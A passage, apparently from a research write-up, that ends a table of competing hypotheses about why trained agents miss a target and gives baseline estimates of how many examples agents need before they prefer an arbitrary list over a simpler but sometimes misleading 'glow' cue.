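| Length matters, but fitness was long for selection | More misses | The extra misses disappear | More misses for whatever is long to encode |
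| Selection lacked means that AI developers have | Few misses with gradient descent | Few misses with gradient descent | Many more misses |

More than one of these could be partly right, so the sizes of the effects would matter more than which row fits best. As a baseline, the earlier formula predicts that if the glow is 60 bits simpler than the arbitrary list, agents should need about 4,100 examples to prefer the list when the glow is misleading 1% of the time, and about 41,600 when it is misleading 0.1% of the time. If they needed far more, the obstacle would probably be how the search works rather than the length of the target.
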